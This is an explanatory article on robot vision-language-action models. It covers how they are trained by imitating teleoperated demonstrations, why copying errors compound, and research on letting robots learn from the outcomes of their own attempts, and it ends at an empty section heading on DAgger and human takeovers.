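# Robot foundation models and learning from the consequences of their own actions

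## Vision-language-action models and how they are trained

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that can control a robot across many different tasks. Previously, researchers trained a separate controller for each robot, task and room. Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output movements. Google DeepMind introduced the term in July 2023 with its model RT-2. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes how the field has moved in the three years since from RT-2 to commercial systems that clean homes they never trained in.

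Most VLAs learn mainly by imitating recordings of people steering robots. Critics object that a model trained this way never learns from the results of its own actions, and they expect this to limit how reliably it can handle objects. Others think that more and better recordings will be enough. Several laboratories have now refined their models on the robots' own attempts, so the critics' premise is only partly true.

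VLAs are trained in three stages. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network already trained on text and pictures from the web. Its developers then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, and it does most of its copying at this stage. In the last stage, post-training, they adapt the model to a particular robot or job. According to Kadam and Parsa, the default in post-training is to keep copying, using recordings from that robot, but some laboratories let a model learn from its own attempts at this stage.

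### One control cycle

A chatbot takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model also accepts pictures, so a user can ask it what is on the table in a photograph. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned two such models into robot controllers without adding parameters. They wrote the robot's movements as text and trained the models to answer a question with a movement.

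The cycle runs like this. The robot's camera takes a picture. Software sends it to the model along with a question of fixed form, "what action should the robot take to", followed by the instruction. The model outputs eight whole numbers. Chebotar and Yu (2023), in *RT-2*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the model, give this example:

1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217

The first number is a flag to continue or stop. The next three change the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, the following three change its rotation, and the last sets how far it opens. Each of the seven movement numbers represents one of 256 equal steps between a minimum and a maximum. If the range is symmetric about zero, 128 means almost no movement, so this string leaves the gripper about where it was along x, moves it about 30 per cent of the maximum in the negative y direction, and moves it nearly 90 per cent of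 the maximum in the positive z direction. Brohan and colleagues define the numbers as displacements, so the same string takes the gripper to a different place depending on where it starts. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) instead describes them as target coordinates.

After the robot carries out the command, the camera takes a new picture and the software sends it with the same question. According to Lee, moving a can across a counter might take dozens of these rounds. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, was far too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and produced one to three commands a second.

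Roboticists call this closed-loop control. It gives the model a kind of feedback, since each new picture shows where the can ended up, but the model's weights stay the same throughout. Kadam and Parsa also note that most VLAs receive the current pictures but no history, so a fumbled grasp affects the next command only through changes visible in those pictures.

A robot's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and in a VLA the neural network is the policy. Training on web data gave RT-2 knowledge that its robot recordings did not contain. Lee describes a test in which researchers set a can of Coca-Cola beside framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift and told the robot to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot did so. But Brohan and colleagues found that the web data added no new motions, and that the robot's physical skills stayed within the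 range of its recordings.

### Chunks and continuous movements

RT-2 output one command per picture. Most later models for handling objects predict an action chunk, a short run of future movements that the robot executes before the model predicts again. The idea comes from ACT, a 2023 system for a cheap two-armed robot, and is attractive partly because it slows the growth of copying errors. *π0* (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, uses chunks of 50 actions. At π0's top speed of 50 commands a second, each chunk covers one second of movement. Based on figures in Kadam and Parsa's survey, the model computes a chunk in about 73 milliseconds.

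Executing actions in chunks makes the robot faster and smoother, but it observes the scene less often. In the simulated tests of *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), the robot completes the whole chunk, 12 actions on one benchmark and 50 on another, before the model plans again. Other systems compute the next chunk while the current one is running so that the robot doesn't stop between chunks.

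Most leading systems have also stopped using the 256 steps, because producing numbers one after another is slow and a coarse grid is poorly suited to fast, delicate handling. They usually use flow matching instead, which generates continuous values from random noise. During training, software blends a chunk of a human operator's movements with a chunk of pure noise in a random proportion. The network receives the blend together with the image and instruction, and learns to output the direction that leads from the noise to the operator's movements. When the robot is at work, the model starts from noise alone and follows its own predicted direction in a few steps to reach a usable chunk. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion parameters, needs four of these steps.

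The random start is useful when operators demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose half of them steered round a cup on the left and half on the right. A network trained with a squared-error penalty to output a single prediction will tend towards the average of the two paths, which goes through the cup. With flow matching, different random starts can lead to different sides, and each run follows one path.

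### Where the demonstrations come from

A demonstration is a recording of a task done well, usually made by a person steering the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robot data for RT-2 were collected. A robot drove to its station in a kitchen or a mock-up of one, then gave the operator an instruction to demonstrate and directions for rearranging the objects first. The operator stood within sight of the robot, holding two virtual reality remotes, and software converted the movement and rotation of a remote into movement and rotation of the gripper. The operator's movements were recorded in the same units that the model would later output, so each moment of the recording was already labeled with the action the model should learn to produce.

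Google's team collected about 130,000 of these episodes, covering 744 instructions such as "place water bottle upright", with 13 robots over 17 months. That is roughly twenty recordings per robot per day. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that teleoperation occupies a physical robot and a person for as long as the recording lasts. As he understands it, only a fraction of what operators record is useful for training.

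Developers now mostly measure datasets in hours rather than episodes, which makes comparison with the older figures awkward. If each of Google's episodes lasted half a minute, they would total about 1,100 hours. Kadam and Parsa put the training data for π0 (2024) at about 10,000 hours and for LingBot-VLA, a 2026 model for two-armed robots, at about 20,000. Part of the growth comes from recordings made without a robot. Xiaomi (2026) pre-trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with hand-held grippers, then used 7,200 hours of its own real-robot data, collected in people's homes, for post-training. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from late 2025, reports a total of 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. By April 2026, according to the company's *GEN-1*, the total had reached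 half a million hours of real-world data.

Data that anyone can download is much scarcer. In October, Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues released what they describe in *FineART* (2026) as the largest open robot dataset with labels for each subtask. It contains 40,543 episodes, fewer than a third of what Google had gathered by 2022.

### The imitation loss

Training a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations is imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. It remains the normal way to train a VLA on robot data; *LA4VLA* (2026) gives the typical recipe as learning to predict actions from the current images and the instruction, on large sets of demonstrations. Like other machine learning, it works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. For RT-1 and RT-2 the loss is

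$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid x_n, \ell_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded moments, $x_n$ is what the camera showed at moment $n$, $\ell_n$ is the instruction, and $a_n$ is the action that the operator took. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$ and gives the operator's action the probability $\pi_\theta(a_n \mid x_n, \ell_n)$. The loss falls when that probability rises. The same calculation trains a chatbot to predict the next word of a text.

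Each training example is one moment from a demonstration. In one example, the instruction is "pick coke can", the camera shows the gripper slightly to one side of the can, and the operator is moving the remote across and down. Software converts the movement into a string of eight numbers, with, say, 91 for the y axis. The model receives the picture and the instruction and assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values. The y-axis number adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to 91 to the loss, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and about 5.5 if the model spreads its probability evenly. The loss treats probability placed on 92 the same as probability placed on 5, although 92 would move the robot to almost the same spot as 91. The software adds up the contributions of all eight numbers, adjusts the weights slightly to make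 the operator's string more probable, and goes on to another moment, possibly from a different kitchen and a different month.

This calculation doesn't depend on what happened after the operator's movement. The dataset includes the next camera picture, but as the input to a separate training example, where the target is the operator's next action. That picture also shows the result of the operator's action. The robot never carried out the model's prediction, so there is no record of what it would have caused.

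The outcome of an attempt is used once, before training begins. In the formal set-up for RT-1, Brohan and colleagues assume that every episode in the dataset ended in success, so somebody has already separated the successful attempts from the failures. Success therefore carries no further information. Multiplying each term of the loss by a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure would not change the total, because every score is 1.

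Flow matching also trains the network to reproduce the demonstrated chunk, but the loss is the squared difference between the direction the network predicts and the direction that leads to that chunk. *ScaleVLA* trains only the part of the model that generates movements, so it runs the much larger vision-language part over the recordings once, stores the results and reuses them throughout training. This works because the images in the dataset never change in response to the model's outputs.

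Some recent VLAs depart from this scheme by also training on failed or autonomous episodes. Developers attach information about how good each episode or action was, so that the model doesn't copy failures as if they were successes. Kadam and Parsa give π0.7 and π*0.6, both from Physical Intelligence, as examples.

### Reward, rollouts and world models

A reward is a number that scores how well things went. In the RT-1 paper, the robot receives a reward at the end of the episode, which is 1 if it did what the instruction asked and 0 if it did not. A rollout is one attempt at a task by the policy itself, including all its observations and actions. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy to get more reward by learning from the outcomes of actions, rather than only by copying examples.

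Brohan and colleagues state the goal of RT-1 in reinforcement learning terms, as a policy that maximises average reward over instructions and starting situations. They then train it by behaviour cloning, with a loss that does not include the reward. This is reasonable because a policy that copied successful operators perfectly would earn the same rewards. The debate over imitation is largely about how far minimising this loss can diverge from maximising reward.

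A world model predicts what a robot will observe next, given the present observation and a chosen action. For example, a policy might take a picture of a gripper closed around a can and output the command to lift. A world model would take that picture and the command and output the next picture, with the can in the air or slipping back to the counter. A world action model is a single network that learns to predict both future images and the robot's actions. Of the 22 main VLAs that Kadam and Parsa compare, they count two that predict future observations, VLA-JEPA and π0.7.

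## What it means to learn from one's own actions

A robot running a VLA gets a new image after it moves, and many such robots will reach again after a missed grasp. The objection that VLAs never learn from their own actions is therefore false if "learn" is taken loosely. The critics mean something narrower, which is easy to miss because a robot can respond to its own actions in three ways that look similar from the outside.

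### Three loops

Every vision-language-action (VLA) model runs a control loop with fixed weights, in which it receives a picture, issues a command and receives a new picture. This loop lets a robot follow a can that rolls away.

In the memory loop, the model also receives a record of the task so far, so an earlier failure can alter a later movement. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) adds such a record to π0.6, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The record combines compressed camera images from up to the last 54 seconds with a written summary of the task, which the model updates as it goes and which can reach back fifteen minutes.

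Torne and colleagues tested the image memory on two tasks where π0.6 tends to get stuck: picking up chopsticks from a table whose height is outside the range in the training data, and opening a fridge that doesn't show which side the door opens on. A closed fridge looks much the same before and after a failed pull, so a model that sees only the current image tends to pull the same way again. With the memory, the robot was much better at changing its approach after a failure. The memory did not change the model's weights, and Torne and colleagues leave memory that lasts beyond a single episode to future work. In the next episode, the robot would therefore be as likely as before to start on the wrong side.

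The critics' objection concerns the training loop, in which a model acts, a person or a sensor records the outcome, and that outcome changes the model's weights. The robot keeps what it gains for later attempts, and developers can copy it to every other robot that runs the model. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses "learning" more broadly, to include adaptation from context as well as changes to the weights. By that definition, the robot at the fridge has learned from experience. The narrower definition suits the dispute over VLAs better, because a robot that has to work out how the door opens again every morning doesn't become more reliable with practice.

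The training loop needs outcomes as well as the robot's own attempts. Suppose developers record a policy's rollouts and train the policy to copy all of them. As Physical Intelligence (2025) pointed out when it announced π*0.6, a VLA refined on its own attempts, this would simply teach the policy to go on making the same mistakes. A short calculation gives the same answer. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning, move the weights in the direction

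$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,\ell)\big]$$

Here $a$ is an action that the policy itself produced, the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make this action more probable, and $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. Copying every rollout alike amounts to setting $A=1$ throughout, and then

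$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x,\ell)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,\ell)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x,\ell)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. On average the adjustments cancel and the policy stays where it was. Copying demonstrations does move the weights, because there the actions come from somebody else.

### Watching an action and choosing it

It matters who chose an action, because people choose for reasons a recording may not show. Statisticians call data observational when the investigator only recorded what others chose to do, and interventional when the investigator set the action.

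Take a robot that has to lift mugs off a table. The mugs are opaque and the camera looks at them from the side, so the picture doesn't show whether a mug is full. The operator who steers the robot filled them, and knows. Say there are 200 mugs, half of them full. The operator lifts the 100 empty ones fast and 95 of the full ones slowly. In careless moments she lifts the other five full ones fast, and four of those spill. Slow lifts never spill. The recordings therefore contain 105 fast lifts and four spills, a rate of about 4 per cent. If the robot now lifts every mug fast, four in five of the full ones spill, which is 40 per cent of all the mugs. In the notation of causal inference,

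$$P(\text{spill}\mid\text{fast})\approx 0.04,\qquad P(\text{spill}\mid do(\text{fast}))=0.40$$

where $do$ marks an action that somebody imposed regardless of the circumstances.

Behaviour cloning reproduces the operator's mixture of speeds without estimating either number. Every mug gives the same picture, and 105 of the 200 pictures go with a fast lift, so a perfect copy lifts fast 52.5 per cent of the time, whether the mug is full or not. It spills 21 per cent of the mugs, while the operator spilled 2 per cent. Deleting the four failed recordings, or adding a million recordings in the same proportions, would hardly change this. If the robot practises instead, and someone records the spills, slow lifts succeed every time and fast ones 60 per cent of the time. The copying policy succeeds 79 per cent of the time on average, so a slow lift has an advantage of +0.21 and a fast one −0.19, and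 training shifts the robot towards slow lifts.

The robot's own attempts are informative here because its choice of speed can depend only on the picture, the instruction and chance, so nothing the camera misses can influence it. If fast lifts go worse than slow ones across identical pictures, the speed is the cause. A second camera looking down into the mugs would also solve the problem by making copying work. How much the distinction matters on a real job depends on how much the operators perceive that the robot's sensors don't.

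### The argument in steps

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Developers train VLAs to copy actions that others chose.
2. Copying does not show a model the results of its own mistakes.
3. A robot cannot handle objects reliably without that information.
4. Therefore a VLA has to train on its own actions before it can handle objects reliably.

Most VLAs still learn only by copying, but the pre-training data that Torne and colleagues used already mixed teleoperated demonstrations with policy rollouts and human corrections. Copying hides the results of a model's mistakes almost by construction, because the imitation loss has no term for what happens after an action. Most of the disagreement is over whether robots need this information to handle objects reliably. That is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how much reliability is required, since a robot that succeeds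 nine times in ten may be impressive in a laboratory but useless in a factory.

Even if a robot needs to learn what mistakes lead to, it may not have to learn this only from its own attempts, because another robot's mistakes might be similar enough. Sergey Levine, a roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that any good decision involves asking whether one action would have turned out better than another. He said it doesn't matter in principle whether the answer comes from a learned simulator, a reward model or a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given situation. But he added that a system can only rehearse with experience it invents for itself, and that information about the world has to come from outside. On this view, a VLA needs data about consequences, and its own attempts are one way to get that data.

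### Who makes the argument, and in what form

In *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (May 2025), Tan, Dou and colleagues argue that these models never see the consequences of their own actions, either in pre-training or in fine-tuning, which typically uses about 50 demonstrations per task. They add a stage of practice in which the model makes several attempts from the same starting scene, and each attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of the others. If one attempt in four succeeds, it has an advantage of 1 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/3. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the software discards the group.

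In simulation tests by Tan and colleagues, a model given a single demonstration to copy succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time, and 15 rounds of practice raised its success rate above 97 per cent. Not all the results support the critics of copying, however. A stronger VLA with enough demonstrations had already reached 96.7 per cent on the benchmark by copying, and practice raised it only to 97.5 per cent.

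In the 2026 position paper *Intelligent Robot Manipulation Requires Self-Directed Learning*, Chen, Sima and colleagues argue that a robot should direct its own learning when it faces a task that its policy can't do and for which it has no demonstrations. The robot first identifies its goals. If told to bring a snack from the drawer, for example, it would break the job into opening the drawer, picking up the snack, delivering it and closing the drawer. Then it acquires the skills it needs from videos of people, recordings of other robots or instruction books where these help, and otherwise by exploring, which they concede is extremely inefficient. Throughout, it monitors its progress with a value function, and it sets itself new sub-goals if the estimate drops sharply or stays too low after a sub-goal.

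In the paper's account, learning from one's own actions differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the robot must do without resets and a clean reward signal. In a laboratory, a person or a simulator puts the objects back after every attempt, but milk spilled in a kitchen stays spilled. A robot at work also has to judge its success from partial camera views. The paper doesn't require a reinforcement learning algorithm, since a vision-language model that estimates progress on the task could serve as the value function. The proposal therefore covers more than training, because a robot can re-plan without changing its weights, though learning from an instruction book isn't learning from one's own actions. The paper contains no experiments, and part of its argument depends on a claim that imitation stops improving as data grow.

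Levine's own position is milder. In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, he presented autonomous experience as a way for robots trained mainly on demonstrations to improve on the job. He had told Patel that copying comes first because learning from experience takes far too long without prior knowledge, and that language models followed the same order, predicting text before they learned by reinforcement. On this account, copying is fine for pre-training, but it would be a mistake to stop there. His company is developing ways for robots to learn from experience, so he has a stake in this view.

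Silver and Sutton, writing about AI in general, argue that the best human data are running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a system that only imitates people is unlikely to surpass them. Their example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. This argument is not very relevant to today's robots, because the complaint about current VLAs is that they fall short of their teleoperators, and a VLA that matched them would already be very useful.

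Their argument about rewards applies better to robots. They want rewards to come from an action's effects, such as whether people who ate a cake liked it, rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. Handling objects provides plenty of such signals, such as whether a mug spills. *Embodied Intelligence from Autonomous Experience*, a Berkeley dissertation, adds an objection specific to robots, arguing against relying on human demonstrations because human and robot bodies differ and good data are scarce.

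### The kittens that moved and the kittens that rode

In a talk that Physics World reported, Silver contrasted AI that takes in human data, like a student cramming for an exam, with AI that learns like a baby exploring its world. Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic experiment behind such comparisons in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. As one kitten walked, a mechanical linkage pulled the other round, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, an apparatus with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so. In 1970 Hein and colleagues had kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kitten passed the test with the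 first eye and failed with the second, so general timidity is unlikely to explain the failures.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues studied kittens that could not walk about. They gave some of them something interesting to watch, toy cars on a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to see depth, and Walk's team concluded that the riders in the original experiment had probably paid less attention. Riding also seems to delay learning without preventing it. In another experiment, from 1970, kittens that had only ridden learned to reach out for an approaching surface once they could walk, but needed more hours.

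The experiment shows at most that the same images can be more useful to a learner whose own movements produced them. We can infer little about VLAs from it, because the riding kitten got images without matching motor commands, while a VLA trains on images paired with the operator's actions and learns from those pairs to pick things up. A VLA also starts from a network already trained on pictures from the web, whereas the kittens were learning to see.

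In another study, published in 1964, Held and Mikaelian had adults wear prisms that shifted their view sideways. People who walked around adapted, but people who steered themselves in a wheelchair did not, although both groups controlled where they went. If robots were similar, practice would help mainly with the movements practised. But some later experimenters found that people adapted to prisms when they were moved passively or did not move at all, so the 1964 result is not a reliable guide to how robots learn.

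### Hard cases

If developers keep demonstrations in which operators fumble a grasp and reach again, a VLA that copies them will retry after a miss, using only its control loop. Levine described to Patel a laundry robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts and, to its developers' surprise, threw the extra one back in the bin. It did the same each time they tried it. Recoveries like this are useful, but a robot with fixed weights doesn't get better at them with practice.

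The robot with the chopsticks is harder to classify. Torne and colleagues let the policy fail, had a person take over and demonstrate a corrected grasp, and trained the model on the correction with the failed attempt still in its memory. When deployed, the robot relies on the memory loop, but in post-training its own failures determined what it learned. In the fridge task, by contrast, the failed pulls came from a demonstrator who did not yet know how the door opened, so the model was copying someone else's retries.

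In a human takeover, the model acts, a person sees it going wrong and steers the robot out of trouble, and the developers train the model on that recording. The model's own action led to the change in its weights, but the model still learns by copying what the person did next, with no measure of how bad its own movement was. Silver and Sutton's definition allows for this. They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience although people are part of that experience. Chen and colleagues treat takeovers as an alternative to self-directed learning and object that a skilled person must watch the robot and step in while it works.

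A VLA that trains on another robot's logged failures, labeled as failures, learns from the results of that robot's actions, not its own. The logs can still be interventional data. If a policy chose the actions based on images saved in the logs, the logs can show that lifting mugs quickly makes them spill. But the VLA will make some mistakes that the other robot never made, and the logs won't include the results of those. If an earlier version of the same model produced the logs, the model has completed one cycle of learning from its own actions, and developers have to run and record the new version to begin another.

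A model trained only on videos of people has none of the three loops. It issues no commands, and the videos don't record the commands that moved the people's hands. In the mug example, it could learn the misleading statistic that fast lifts rarely end in a spill. Levine compared this to watching sport for a year and only then finding out that you have to play tennis. Someone who knew beforehand would have watched for different things.

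At the other extreme, some recent systems combine all three. *AWAM-0* (2026) is a world action model. During training, it updates part of its network using scores from its rollouts. During deployment, it retrieves records of earlier experience and can revise its plan using feedback from execution.

| System | Control loop: reacts to new images | Memory loop: adapts within a task | Training loop: outcomes of its own actions change its weights |
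|---|---|---|---|
| VLA trained only on demonstrations, with or without retries | Yes | Usually not | No |
| VLA trained on another robot's logged failures | Yes | Usually not | No, the outcomes are another robot's |
| VLA improved by human takeovers | Yes | Only if it has a memory | Yes, through a person |
| VLA with memory, from Torne and colleagues (chopstick task) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a person |
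| VLA after practice, from Tan and colleagues | Yes | Only if it has a memory | Yes, in simulation |
| *AWAM-0* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video model that has only watched people | No | No | No |

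## Why copying errors grow, and how human corrections help

A policy that copies demonstrations is most accurate in situations close to those in the demonstrations, and each error takes the robot a little further from them. This problem arises whenever developers train by copying alone, in pre-training or fine-tuning, and appears only when the robot acts on its own.

Suppose a robot has to slide a hanger into the collar of a shirt. In the recordings, the tip of the hanger goes in near the middle of the opening. The policy brings it in a centimetre too far to the left, an error small enough to add little to the training loss. The next picture shows the tip resting on the edge of the collar. Few recordings contain that view, so the network's output is less reliable there. It outputs the forward push that operators made at about this point, and the collar folds over. No recording shows a crumpled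 collar under a hanger, so the next movement is close to a guess.

Roboticists call the mismatch between the recorded situations and the ones the robot encounters "distribution shift", and the growth of the errors "compounding error". Physical Intelligence uses compounding error to explain why, with demonstrations alone, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

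### The penalty for length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 (all is well) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability per step that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. If $C$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the copy, then

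$$C(\hat\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The probability that the copy has departed from the expert by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. The two incur the same cost until the copy departs, and in the worst case the copy then incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Adding up $t\varepsilon$ over all $T$ steps gives about $T^2\varepsilon/2$, which is rounded up to $T^2\varepsilon$ in the bound.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the robot never recovers from a mistake, so a robot that does recover will do better than the bound. It also counts each action as either right or wrong, and takes $\varepsilon$ as given regardless of the task's length.

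Suppose a robot has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of leaving familiar situations for good. The chance that it gets through 100 steps without doing so is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent, and for 200 steps it is about 82 per cent. The expected number of steps spent off course is

$$T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}0.999^{t}$$

which rises from about 5 to about 19. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the time off course, as the bound would suggest. If the robot always got back on course after one step, the two figures would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

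Real tasks can have far more steps. At 50 commands a second, a robot receives 3,000 in a minute, and with the same slip rate per command it would finish a one-minute task about 5 per cent of the time. To finish nine times in ten, it could slip only about once in 28,000 commands. These figures treat each command as a separate decision, but a policy that outputs chunks of commands makes far fewer decisions.

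### When longer tasks are no harder to copy

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that longer tasks aren't necessarily harder to copy. A demonstration of a longer task contains more examples, so the error rate per step can be lower. In their analysis, the number of demonstrations limits the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in a run, and this limit doesn't depend on the length of the run.

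In the example above, the slip rate for the 200-step task would then be 0.05 per cent instead of 0.1. The robot would get through without a slip 90 per cent of the time, as it did with 100 steps. The expected time off course would be about 10 steps, so it would double with the length of the task instead of quadrupling.

The proof compares whole runs. Start the expert and the copy in the same situation. Until their first disagreement they go through the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is steering. Developers can therefore estimate it from the expert's recordings, which are the data they have. The resulting guarantee is

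$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the most reward a run can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses among, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The total reward must not grow with length, as when a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every step earns reward, $R$ equals $T$ and the penalty is proportional to length.
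- Training must minimise the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that RT-1 and RT-2 used.
- The same weights must serve every step, as they do in a VLA.
- The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. If the expert varies and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.
- The expert's policy must be among those that the network can represent.

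The last condition is the hardest for robots to meet. For example, the operator who knew which mugs were full was following a rule that no policy can represent from the camera's side view. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best available policy makes errors at some rate per step, the penalty for length can return.

Their experiments met this condition because they gave the copy the same network architecture as the expert. They trained copies of experts that controlled a simulated walking figure and played the Atari game BeamRider. When they lengthened the runs from 50 steps to 500, the copies did not fall further behind their experts, and in BeamRider the gap shrank. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the copies did worse on longer sequences, apparently because the task itself became harder to represent. No human demonstrated any of these tasks. Foster and colleagues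 expect that copying is sometimes unstable in practice, for reasons that their assumptions leave out.

### Why movements are harder to copy than words

The argument about whole runs works only if the copy can agree with the expert exactly. A model that chooses from a list of words can do this, but a gripper position is a continuous quantity, and a robot copying a 30-millimetre movement may move 30.02 millimetres. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function closely from exact samples and still have essentially no chance of matching its value exactly at a new point. The copy therefore differs slightly from the expert at every step, and how far it strays depends on whether these differences die out or grow.

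They prove that these errors can grow exponentially, even in a setting that looks safe. The physical system settles down after a disturbance, both by itself and under the expert's control, and the expert acts smoothly and never at random. The learner sees only demonstrations and must produce a policy that responds smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For some systems of this kind, any such learner ends up after $T$ steps with an error at least about $1.05^T$ times the copying error, until the larger error reaches a cap. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. Ignoring constants, a copying error of a thousandth of a millimetre would become about 17 millimetres after 200 steps.

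The difficulty is that a good expert hardly ever drifts, so the recordings contain almost nothing about how to steer back. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate it with a single number $x$, the distance from the right path, which changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=\pm\rho\,x_t+u_t,\qquad \rho>1$$

Here $u_t$ is the learner's correction, and the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. If it corrects in proportion to the distance, with $u_t=kx_t$, each step multiplies the distance by $\rho+k$ if the sign is plus and by $k-\rho$ if it is minus. For any $k$, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of $\rho$ or more. With $\rho=1.05$, a correction that would bring the distance to zero in one step if the sign were plus makes it more than double at every step if the sign is minus.

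This toy system would diverge even if nobody steered it. The proof uses a larger system that would settle if left alone, but a learner that did nothing would not be imitating the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated that larger system, random commands kept it closer to the path than any of the policies they trained. Training lowered plain behaviour cloning's error on held-out demonstrations, but it got worse at controlling the system. This is awkward for developers because held-out demonstrations are the easiest test to run.

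The theorem shows that such systems exist, not that hanging a shirt is one of them. It also doesn't cover policies that commit to several actions at once, react abruptly, or choose at random in a way that depends on the situation, so these may avoid the exponential growth in error. In the simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions from noise much as flow matching does, did better than plain behaviour cloning, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. However, if a system is unstable without steering and has enough dimensions, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can prevent exponential growth in the worst case.

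Rounding movements to a grid, as RT-2 does with its 256 steps, makes exact copying possible again. But the rounding makes each movement slightly inaccurate, and according to Simchowitz and colleagues, that error can also compound exponentially.

### Chunks and deliberate disturbances

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that action chunking and exploratory data collection each stop the exponential growth of copying errors, under different conditions.

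Action chunks work if the system is stable without steering, meaning that two runs that start slightly apart and receive the same commands draw together. Observing the scene less often is normally a drawback of chunks, but here it helps because the policy can't react wrongly to its own small deviations during a chunk. If the chunk is long enough, the system's stability shrinks those deviations before the next decision. A robot arm is roughly stable in this sense when the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. The objects it handles may not be, since a hanger that has started to slide off a rail keeps sliding.

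Where the system isn't stable by itself, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the demonstrations also show how the expert brings it back. This requires an expert who can recover from small pushes. In simulations of a running figure called HalfCheetah, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert about the learner's own attempts. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise was more reliable than those methods, partly because the early policies behaved so badly that their attempts were of little use for learning.

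Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, the expert never has to see the learner's own mistakes. They assume that the policy observes the full state of a system without randomness, whereas a VLA works from camera images of a world where cloth crumples differently each time. The noise also teaches recovery only near the expert's path, and a collar that has folded over is far from that path.

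### Are robots worse off than chatbots?

Compounding errors can affect language models as well as robots. Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike its training data, and Foster and colleagues treat text generation as a case of imitation learning. A language model that operates software also has to deal with the results of its actions. Physical Intelligence therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it argues that compounding errors hurt robots more because a language model produces a static output while a robot keeps interacting with its surroundings.

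Copying errors are probably a bigger problem for robots than for language models. Because words come from a finite list, copying errors in text grow at most with the square of the text's length, and under the conditions of Foster and colleagues they may not grow with length at all. For continuous movements, they can grow exponentially in the worst case. Physical mistakes can also be harder to undo, as when a robot drops a burger on the floor. Still, the success of language models is a poor measure of what copying can achieve, since developers also refine them by reinforcement learning. The theorems also concern worst cases, so they don't show how large the difference between robots and language models is on ordinary tasks.

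### DAgger and human takeovers

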